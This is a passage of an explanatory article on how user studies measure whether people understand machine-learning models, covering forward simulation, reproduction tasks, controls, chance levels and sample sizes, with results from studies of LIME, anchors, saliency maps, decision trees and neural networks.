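# Human-subject measures of interpretability: how user studies test whether people understand a model

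## What it means to measure interpretability with people

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal, using patterns learned from past examples. A model is interpretable to the degree that people can understand it well enough to do things like predict its next output or notice when it is wrong. Many models combine so many learned numbers that nobody can follow them. Researchers therefore build simpler models and produce explanations, meaning any information given to people about how a model works or why it gave an output. Human-subject measures test whether these efforts succeed. Researchers give people a task that should be easier for someone who understands the model, and score how well they do it.

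An accurate model can still lead to harmful decisions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive. A test on past records would have counted the pattern as correct. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that interpretability is needed in cases like this, where nobody has fully specified what the model should get right. They argue that it isn't needed when mistakes have minor consequences or when long use has already validated the system, as with postal code sorting.

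### A model to work through and an explanation added afterwards

A small invented model will serve as the example throughout. A bank scores loan applicants as follows:

score = 2 × income band + 3 × years in job − 4 × missed payments

The model approves anyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant in income band 3, with 2 years in the job and 1 missed payment, scores 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, so the model refuses the loan.

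This model is transparent in the strictest sense that Lipton distinguishes, simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, and he denies that any family of models is automatically simulatable. A loan formula with 400 inputs would have the same form as the one above, but no loan officer could work through it by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of models that are supposed to be understandable by design, still uses the idea, and caps the depth of decision trees to make them simulatable. The cap is a sensible design rule, but it doesn't show that people can follow a tree of that depth.

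Lipton contrasts transparency with explanations added after the fact, which may be useful without revealing how the model works. These explanations include written justifications, similar past cases and, most commonly in user studies, feature attributions. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, the scores could be +6 for income, +6 for time in job and −4 for the missed payment. The attribution is exact for a formula this simple, but it is usually an approximation for a large neural network. LIME, a widely used attribution method, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and reports the linear model's weights.

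On images, researchers draw the attribution as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions that mattered most. In the common version Lipton describes, a program calculates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. He warns that each map holds only for its own image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. He worries more that developers who tune explanations until people like them may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He therefore asks anyone who claims interpretability to define it first. If an explanation is added after the model is trained, he also asks them to state an objective for it and show evidence that it meets that objective.

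### Turning understanding into a score

That evidence is hard to get because understanding can't be observed directly. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) asks how anyone can know, when a system explains itself to a user, that the explanation worked and that the user now understands the system. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats interpretability as a latent property that connects how a model is designed and presented to how people behave. Researchers can neither set nor measure this property directly, but they can vary the number of inputs, the visibility of the formula or the layout of the screen, and then measure behaviour, such as how well people predict the model's output or how closely they follow it.

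On this view, there is no reason to expect a single number to measure interpretability. A change to the display could help people with one task and make them worse at another, so anyone claiming interpretability has to say for which task. The table lists six tasks for the refused loan applicant.

| Measure | What the participant sees and answers | What the researcher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output (forward simulation) | The applicant's details, without the model's output. Will the model approve or refuse? | Whether the answer matches the model's refusal |
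| Reproducing the output (reproduction) | The details and the formula. Work out the score. | Whether the participant arrives at 8, and how long it takes |
| Anticipating a change (counterfactual simulation) | The details and the refusal. What would the model output if the applicant had missed no payments? | Whether the participant answers "approve", since the score would be 12 |
| Following the model | The details and the model's score of 8. What score would you give? | How far the participant's final figure lies from 8 |
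| Detecting an error | The refusal, and a note in the file that the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. Should the refusal stand? | Whether the participant overturns it |
| Doing the task better | The details and the model's output. Would you lend? | How often such decisions turn out right over many applicants, compared with those of people who lack the model or the explanation |

When people predict, reproduce or anticipate a model's output, the right answer depends only on the model, not on whether refusing this applicant was wise. When people must also judge the applicant, the right answer depends on the facts of the case too. Following the model closely then helps when the model is right but hurts when it is wrong. Someone who can calculate the model's output of 8 perfectly might still miss the note about the bank's mistake.

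### Experts, lay people, or no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how real the task is. At the most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, professionals do their own job, or a shortened version of it, with the explanation in hand. Loan officers decide on applications, for example, and doctors make diagnoses. The explanation is held to a tough standard, which is how much one written by another person would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, such as forward simulation, which is cheaper and lets a researcher control things like time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces participants with a program that calculates a stand-in for quality, such as the number of inputs in the formula (three, for the loan model).

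Each cheaper level depends on work at a more expensive one. Counting inputs is evidence about interpretability only if somebody has already shown that people understand shorter formulas better. A simplified task is informative only if it keeps what matters about the real one, and researchers have had to test whether such proxy tasks do. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses this scheme to sort evaluations, now for explanations from language models.

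### The parts of a user study

The first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues has nearly all the standard parts of a user study. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a model. The model was linear, which means that it multiplied each input by a fixed number and added up the results, as the loan model does. In the training phase, participants went through ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and later the actual price, to get used to the market and the model. In the test phase, they saw twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

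The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. Four groups had the model, with either two or eight inputs and its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose the apartments and rounded the predictions so that all four groups with the model saw identical predictions. Any difference in behavior between those four groups therefore had to come from the display.

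A control condition is the version of a study that lacks the thing under test. The groups without the formula and the group without the model are both controls, but for different claims. Comparing a visible formula with a hidden one shows what visibility adds, while comparing either with no model shows whether the model helps people at all. Many studies skip such controls and compare one explanation with another. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), who surveyed 97 papers with user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, point out that one explanation will always come out on top in such a comparison, even if it is no better than having none.

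A control is also the best guard against misreading a raw score, because people can do well on these tasks without understanding the model. The score they can get that way is the chance level, and it is often not 50%. Suppose the loan model refuses 70 of 100 applicants. A participant who always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time. If the model is correct about 90 of the 100, a participant who has never seen it but can tell who will repay agrees with it 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ruled out the second strategy by choosing test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, which lowers that participant's score to 50%. Even so, their participants correctly predicted the model's output on 63% of text items and 71% of tabular ones before seeing any explanation, so an explanation that added nothing would have seemed to help if the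 scores had been compared with 50%.

To prevent another leak, Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and tested people on a different set in their forward simulation test. Otherwise, participants who saw the attributions +6, +6 and −4 for an applicant could predict the model's score for that applicant by adding the numbers to get 8, without understanding the model. They found that three earlier studies had not taken this precaution.

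Researchers also have to decide how many versions each participant sees. Each person sees one version in a between-participants study, as in the apartment experiment, and several in a within-participants study. The within-participants design needs fewer people, so it suits studies of experts who are hard to recruit; Rong and colleagues cite one with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists. Of the studies they reviewed, slightly over 55% are between participants, around 30% are within, and the rest are a mixture. The drawback of the within-participants design is that people carry over what they learned from one version to the next. In *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people reason with feature attributions, each participant worked through two sessions of ten trials, with one type of explanation, or none, per session. The researchers always put a session without explanations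 first, because seeing explanations earlier would have taught participants something about the model. Other researchers shuffle the order from person to person.

Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. Rong and colleagues say, for example, that a study of how well bank customers understand loan approval decisions should not recruit only computer science students. But researchers often do not know whom they have recruited. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies and found 152 that were meant for lay users only. In 107 of those, there was no sign that the researchers had asked participants whether they had a technical background.

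Preregistration means filing the hypotheses, the measures, the rules for excluding data and the planned number of participants before collecting any data. It stops researchers from running many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. It also records where they did not predict the direction of a result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would be best at predicting the output of a short, visible formula and would follow it more closely. For cases where the model made mistakes, they predicted only that the groups would differ, because they thought someone who understands a model might be better at correcting it or more inclined to believe it.

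The field is weakest in the number of participants it uses. Suppose 60% of people without an explanation would correctly predict the loan model's output for one applicant, and an explanation would raise that to 70%. A study with two groups and one question per person needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs fewer people if each person is asked about many applicants. Calculating the required sample size in advance is called a power analysis, and Peters and Carman found none in 88.1% of the 126 quantitative papers they reviewed. Samples are typically small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found an average of about 95 participants, with fewer than 100 in 81 of the studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable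 AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 participants, and 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer.

Small samples matter most when a study finds no effect. With a dozen people per group, it is very hard to tell whether the explanation made no difference or the study was too small to detect one. Even so, about 68% of the papers that Peters and Carman reviewed drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 127 of those 150 papers gave no reason for their sample size.

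### How rarely researchers run such studies

Most papers on explainable AI don't report any tests with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers from Scopus, a large database of research literature. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. The researchers read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported a human study, or 0.7% of the whole collection.

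The true share is almost certainly higher. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", the most common term, so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a user study. Peters and Carman had already found 220 papers with user studies by July 2022. Suh and colleagues allow for error and note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

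Reviews that read a narrower set of papers more closely report figures higher than 0.7%. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, so roughly one paper in twenty reached Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding level. A third of the papers gave only hand-picked examples as evidence. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The answers showed user studies in 11% of the papers, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Researchers can test faithfulness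 without recruiting anyone. The language model agreed with the researchers' own reading on 88% of the answers they checked, a sample of only 25, so the percentages are approximate. For papers that propose new methods, one in ten to one in five is probably a fairer estimate than 0.7%.

Not every human study measures understanding. Many of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues accepted asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part.

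## Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's output for an input they haven't seen before, which they should be able to do if they understand the model. To run such a test on the loan model, a researcher could first show participants twenty past applicants along with the model's decisions. Half of the participants would also get an explanation of each decision, such as the attributions +6, +6 and −4. All participants would then see twenty new applicants without the decisions and predict whether the model approved or refused each one.

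The score is the share of new applicants for whom a participant's answer matches the model's, whether or not the model was right. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a model that identifies birds, reports matches with the model separately from correct answers, because being able to name the right bird is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the model's mistake. When a model outputs a number, researchers measure how far each guess is from the model's prediction, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices.

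The effect of an explanation is the accuracy of people who had it minus the accuracy of people in the control condition. If participants with attributions correctly predict 75% of the loan decisions and participants without them correctly predict 68%, the effect is 7 percentage points.

Researchers must also decide whether participants can see the explanation during the test. Hiding it tests what people have learned about the model, while showing it tests whether they can read and apply it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the explanation on the screen and withheld only the model's choice between two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

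### High scores without understanding

Sometimes participants can read the answer off the explanation. For example, the LIME display that Hase and Bansal used includes LIME's estimate of the model's output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe the extreme case, an "explanation" that merely encodes the model's prediction. Everyone who had it would score 100% and learn nothing about how the model works. Hase and Bansal prevent this by testing participants on separate cases without explanations.

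Participants can also score well on an accurate model by guessing the true label, unless the test includes enough of the model's mistakes. Hase and Bansal's balancing guards against both this strategy and one-sided answers. For the loan model, correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct refusals and wrong refusals would each make up a quarter of the test, so someone who always gives the true label or always answers "approve" would get only half of the items right. The balanced test contains more mistakes than participants would ordinarily see, because the neural networks in the study were right on more than 80% of ordinary cases. The researchers told participants about the balancing and checked that they had understood it.

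A score can also rise when people skip the hard items. This happened by design in the user study in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which tested a new kind of explanation. An anchor is a rule that, when it applies, almost guarantees a particular output from the model. For example, a model that classifies film reviews might almost always label a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad". That anchor doesn't help people predict the output for reviews that don't contain both words.

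The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They looked through ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then two. At each stage, they predicted the model's output on ten random cases. They were asked to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Ribeiro and colleagues calculated coverage, the share of cases people answered, and precision, the share of those answers that matched the model. The table gives the results for a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The last column is precision multiplied by coverage, so it is approximate.

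| Explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Correct predictions, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9% | 78.5% | 71% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 54% |

After seeing one anchor, people made no mistakes on the cases they answered, but they skipped more than half. People who saw one LIME explanation made many mistakes but still predicted more of the cases correctly. If everyone had guessed by coin toss on the cases they skipped, accuracy would have been about 72% with one anchor and 66% with one LIME explanation, but about 73% with two anchors and 81% with two LIME explanations. The results therefore don't show which type of explanation better helps people predict the model in general.

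There is still a case for scoring precision. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people hardly understand a model if they think they know what it will do and are often wrong, and knowing when a rule doesn't apply is surely part of understanding it. People also predicted faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the census data compared with 28.5 with one LIME explanation. But precision alone favours explanations that cover very few cases, so Hase and Bansal required an answer on every item.

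### Five kinds of explanation in one test

With these precautions in place, Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second test with a different explanation and dataset. After exclusions, 39 tests and 2,166 predictions remained. Half of the study used short excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other half used the same kind of census records as the anchors study.

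Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five words or attributes with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule of the kind described above.
- Prototype came from a separate network that classifies an input by finding the stored example most similar to it, and showed participants that example.
- Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the model's output flipped.
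- Composite combined the other four.

The forward simulation test had two rounds. In the first, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. In the second, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. The effect of the explanations was the change in accuracy from the first round to the second.

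The researchers also ran a counterfactual simulation test. Participants saw an input, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output. Half of the edits changed the output, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

The next table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval. The two middle columns pool both tests and the last two pool both kinds of data, so each prediction counts once in each pair of columns.

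| Explanation | Text, both tests | Tabular, both tests | Forward, both kinds of data | Counterfactual, both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
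| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold differ clearly from zero. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points (p = .014) across the forward and counterfactual tests combined, and Prototype raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = .032). None of the five estimates in the forward column differs clearly from zero, and three are slightly negative.

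Even the two clear results deserve some caution. The table holds twenty comparisons, and if no explanation had any effect, about one in twenty would still fall below p = .05 by chance. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for this. The margins of error are also so wide that the study could easily have missed a useful gain. For example, LIME's effect on forward simulation could be anywhere from about −3 to +15 points. The study is good evidence that none of these explanations makes a model easy to predict, but only weak evidence that any particular one is useless.

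One item from the counterfactual test shows how an explanation can fail. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version, which the model classified as negative, replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited sentence. LIME gave all three replaced words tiny weights, suggesting that replacing them would not change the output. Only 7 of the 13 answers participants gave after seeing explanations were correct.

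Participants didn't seem to notice which explanations helped them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the model's output. LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings on both text and tabular data. A researcher who had only asked for ratings would have picked Composite as one of the best methods, yet it improved accuracy on tabular data by only a third of a point. Hase and Bansal also checked, within the counterfactual test, whether people predicted better when they had rated the explanation higher. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The range for tabular data was nearly the same, so a small link between ratings and accuracy is still possible.

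Colin and colleagues object to the order of the rounds in Hase and Bansal's study. The round with explanations always came second and used the same examples and test inputs as the first, so practice alone could have improved the scores. Hase and Bansal had no group that went through both rounds without explanations, so they couldn't measure the effect of practice. The objection mainly weakens the evidence for the two gains, because practice would make explanations look more helpful than they are, and most of the explanations didn't appear to help.

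Memory is a more plausible reason for the poor results. Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they found it hard to remember what they had learned until the prediction round. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) inserted a test item after every two training examples so that participants had less to remember, but still found no explanation that definitely helped people predict a model's output. Researchers still use the two-phase design. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, applies it to explanations that language models write about themselves.

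### What people learn from examples alone

People can get much better at predicting a model's output without seeing any explanations. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) showed this with a model that answers questions about photographs. The model behaved in odd but regular ways. For example, when asked for the colour of a small object, it might name the most prominent colour in the picture, even if the object wasn't there.

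The researchers recruited 280 people online and showed each of them 100 photographs, all paired with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Participants trained on the first 50 photographs and were tested on the last 50. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, which the researchers call failure prediction. Others predicted the model's exact answer out of about a thousand possible ones, which is forward simulation in the strict sense.

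For exact answers, two simple rules served as baselines. Always guessing "no", the model's most common answer, would be right 13.4% of the time, and always guessing its most common answer to the question at hand would be right 31.4% of the time. Participants who had no feedback during training scored 21.3%. Those who saw the model's real answer after each guess scored 51.1%, so they had learned more than its most common answer to each question. On "What time is it?", for instance, they learned that the model answers with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time. In failure prediction, always answering "correct" would score 58.3%. Participants without feedback scored 62.7%, and feedback added about 13 points.

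Then the researchers added explanations. Some participants saw how confident the model was in its top five answers, but not the answers themselves. Others saw maps of the parts of the image and the words in the question that the model gave weight to, or a map from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a particular answer. None of these made a statistically significant difference, whether people saw them throughout, only in training, or only in the test. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they noticed that it was easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

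Hase and Bansal count this study among those that explained the same items they tested people on. That could have inflated the scores of people who saw explanations, but it can't account for the lack of improvement. They also write that no earlier study had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them. That seems too harsh, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues did compare feedback alone with feedback plus explanations. Without that comparison, the explanations would have seemed to help, because people given both feedback and explanations did far better than people given neither.

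An explanation helps people predict a model's output only if it adds to what they can work out from the outputs alone. If the outputs follow a visible pattern, people may find it without help. An explanation helps most when the pattern is simple but people wouldn't think to look for it.

### When saliency maps help

In one of the three tests that Colin and colleagues ran, the model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and largely ignored the animal. Someone who looks at the animals will have trouble predicting its outputs, but an attribution map that keeps highlighting the snow shows them that the model relies on the background.

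The study had 1,150 participants, and each saw only one version, which avoids the practice problem in Hase and Bansal's design. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new ones, and repeated this twice more with new images. Six of the groups also saw saliency maps during training, with a different attribution method for each group. Nobody saw maps during the test, but participants could look back at the training images, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

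Two further groups served as controls. One saw no maps, and the other saw maps of whatever stands out visually in the image, computed without reference to the model. These controls test whether a map of any kind helps, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

Colin and colleagues score each method by its utility, which is a ratio:

utility after K training images = accuracy with explanations ÷ accuracy without explanations

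Both accuracies come from people who have studied the same K images. The researchers combine the results after 5, 10 and 15 images into one score by taking the area under the curve. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The table lists the combined scores and marks methods that did significantly better than no explanation with a dagger (†).

| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
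|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (sensitivity to each pixel) | 1.06 | 1.13 † | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 † | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 † | 1.13 † | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 † | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 † | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 on huskies and wolves is a large effect. Averaged over the three tests, people who had studied its maps correctly predicted the model's output on about 82% of images, compared with about 62% for people without maps. By design, the model was wrong on half of the images, so being able to tell huskies from wolves did not help people predict its output.

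The second test used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The maps could highlight the veins or the edge of the leaf. Three methods helped people predict the model's output, but less than they had with huskies and wolves. The ranking of the methods also changed. Saliency was among the worst on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves.

The ratio makes it hard to compare scores across these tests. People without maps already predicted the model's output correctly on about 75% of the leaf images, so even a perfect score with maps would have given a utility of only about 1.33, just below what Grad-CAM reached on the huskies. A difference in percentage points is easier to read, but a high baseline also limits how large it can be.

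The third test used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which the model often confused, and half of its outputs were again wrong. No method helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is a limit of attribution maps in general. A map can show that the model relied on the ears, but not whether pointed or rounded ears count in favour of a red fox. If the highlighted parts look alike in both classes, knowing where to look doesn't help people predict the output. The researchers measured this similarity and found that maps helped less where it was greater. The idea is convincing for the foxes, but the evidence comes from six methods on just three pairs of classes, and other differences between the three tests could have produced the same pattern.

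### Reading an explanation and remembering it

A saliency map explains one output at a time, so people have to piece together the model's general behavior from several maps. Other explanations describe the whole model at once. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two of these. One was a set of weights, much like the formula of the loan model. The other was a decision tree, in which the reader reaches an answer by following a few questions, such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 11. Both were simplified stand-ins for a neural network. The researchers chose the test cases so that each explanation matched the network's output on 90% of them, which means someone who applied either explanation perfectly would score 90%.

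In an initial study, 24 students thought aloud, and they used the same explanation in different ways. Given weights, some made a rough calculation by multiplying only the largest weights by their values. Others remembered only whether each attribute counted for or against an answer, and judged by eye whether its value was high or low. Given a tree, students followed the branches from the top. When the tree was hidden, they tried to do this from memory and sometimes got a detail wrong, as when one student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold of 0.72.

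The main study had 340 online participants, who predicted the network's outputs for either wines or mushrooms. Their explanations of the network used weights, a tree or a mixture of the two, and were shown for some predictions and hidden for others. Participants learned the network's real output after each of their 40 predictions. Another 300 people had failed a check on whether they understood the instructions and the explanations, so the results describe only those who passed, roughly half of the people who signed up.

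People given a tree predicted the model's output much better when they could see the tree. On mushrooms, they predicted 78.7% of outputs with the tree on the screen and 63.9% without it. On wines, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. For people given weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalise. That fits the wine data, where people with hidden weights scored 72.3%, well above people with a hidden tree. It fits the mushroom data less well, because people scored only 65.6% even with the weights visible. Hiding the weights may have made no difference there because they had helped people little to begin with.

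Neither kind of explanation is always better. The researchers attribute the tree's advantage on mushrooms partly to the data, in which the attributes' effects don't simply add up, and partly to the tree being slightly smaller than the one for wines. To find out which strategies people had used, they fitted a computer model of human reasoning to the participants' answers. The results suggested that judging by eye worked much better than arithmetic on wines (73.3% against 48.1%) but worse on mushrooms (52.8% against 62.7%), where the numbers were easier to handle. Because these figures come from simulated users, they give only a plausible account of what the participants did.

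*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also separates using an explanation from learning from it. It tested a different kind of explanation, which gives ranges of input values that would lead to a different output. These explanations helped people make decisions when shown alongside the AI's prediction, but when people had to mimic the AI, the researchers found no significant difference between the types of explanation.

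Every participant in *Rules or Weights?* saw some explanation, so its scores can't be compared with those of people who learned from the network's outputs alone. People scored 63.9% with the tree hidden, which may reflect what they remembered of the tree or what anyone would have learned from the feedback.

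## Reproducing the model's output

In a reproduction task, the participant has the whole model, or a set of controls that operate it, and has to arrive at its output. Someone who has the loan formula, for example, can calculate the output without studying the model's past decisions. Many researchers use "simulation" both for this task and for predicting the output of a hidden model (forward simulation). A forward simulation score depends on what people have learned about the model, whereas a reproduction score depends mostly on how much work it takes to run the model and how often people make mistakes while doing it.

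### Counting the steps

For the refused applicant, the work looks like this:

1. 2 × 3 = 6 (income band)
2. 3 × 2 = 6 (years in job)
3. 4 × 1 = 4 (missed payments)
4. 6 + 6 = 12
5. 12 − 4 = 8
6. Is 8 at least 10? No, so the model refuses.

That makes six operations. A loan formula with 400 inputs would need 400 multiplications, 399 additions or subtractions and one comparison, or 800 operations in all.

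In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed using this kind of count to estimate how hard a model is to run by hand. Their program counts the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. These include steps a person would barely notice, such as looking up a value, so the loan model's count would be higher than six. In a decision tree, each branching point takes three operations, and the end of the path takes two more. In one of their examples, an input that passed through five branching points took 17 operations, and one that passed through ten in the same tree took 32. A tree can therefore take much more work to run for one applicant than for another, while a weighted formula takes the same work for everyone.

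People's performance also seems to depend more on the length of the path they follow than on the size of the tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), 69 people answered 98 questions about decision trees. How deep a person had to go into the tree to answer the question mattered most, ahead of the number of leaves or the depth of the whole tree. This is a reason to cap a tree's depth, since the cap limits the longest path anyone has to follow.

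An operation count measures the work of following every step, but a person who understands the model can often skip some. For example, an applicant with four years in the job and no missed payments already has 12 points, so the model will approve the loan whatever the income band.

### Running three kinds of model by hand

Slack and colleagues tested how well people can run models by giving 1,000 online recruits a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network each, in random order. A logistic regression is a weighted sum, like the loan score, with a final step that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The neural network passed the results of several such sums into further sums. It was tiny, with at most five inputs and a hidden layer of three nodes. The researchers had planned a version with ten inputs but dropped it because people took too long in a pilot study.

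The tree looked like a flow chart. The other two models came as worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and total, so participants needed only arithmetic. The inputs had names like "a" and "b" and came from invented data, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject.

Participants first worked out whether the model would output yes or no for a given input. The researchers then changed one value slightly and asked for the new output, a form of counterfactual simulation. For this "what if" question, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in with new ones. Half of the correct answers were yes, and half of the changes flipped the output, so someone guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

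| Model | Original input | "What if" question | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did clearly better with trees than with either of the other models. They also did better with logistic regression than with the neural network on the "what if" question, but the difference on the original input was not statistically significant. The 54% they scored with the neural network was not significantly better than guessing after the researchers applied a strict correction for running 28 tests. Without the correction, the p-value would be about .03.

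These scores are low for people who had the entire model in front of them, which suggests that being able to see every number in a model doesn't mean people can use it. If everyone either worked out the answer correctly or tossed a coin, only about 54% of participants ran the tree correctly, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the neural network. The true figures could be lower, because someone who makes an arithmetic mistake can still land on the right side of the threshold.

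A correct answer does not show much understanding. On the last line of the logistic regression worksheet, participants had to calculate 1 ÷ (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is zero or more, so anyone who understood the formula could have skipped the calculation and checked whether the total was negative. A participant who filled in every blank without noticing this would get the same score.

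Slack and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the operation count rose. People did take longer, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. But accuracy fell with the count only for decision trees. The other two model types showed no clear trend, perhaps because their counts covered a narrow range. The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. However, the only models of that size in the study were neural networks, so they couldn't tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the difficulty.

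They also found that people answered the "what if" question much faster than the original one, and took this as a sign that people were reasoning about the change instead of working through the model again. That is plausible for trees, where accuracy stayed at 77%. For neural networks, people may have given up and guessed.

Trees also have an advantage over neural networks when the model controls a machine. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a user study with two driving tasks. People worked out a controller's output more accurately and more quickly from a tree, or from the same tree written as a paragraph, than from a neural network.

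### Which steps take people longest

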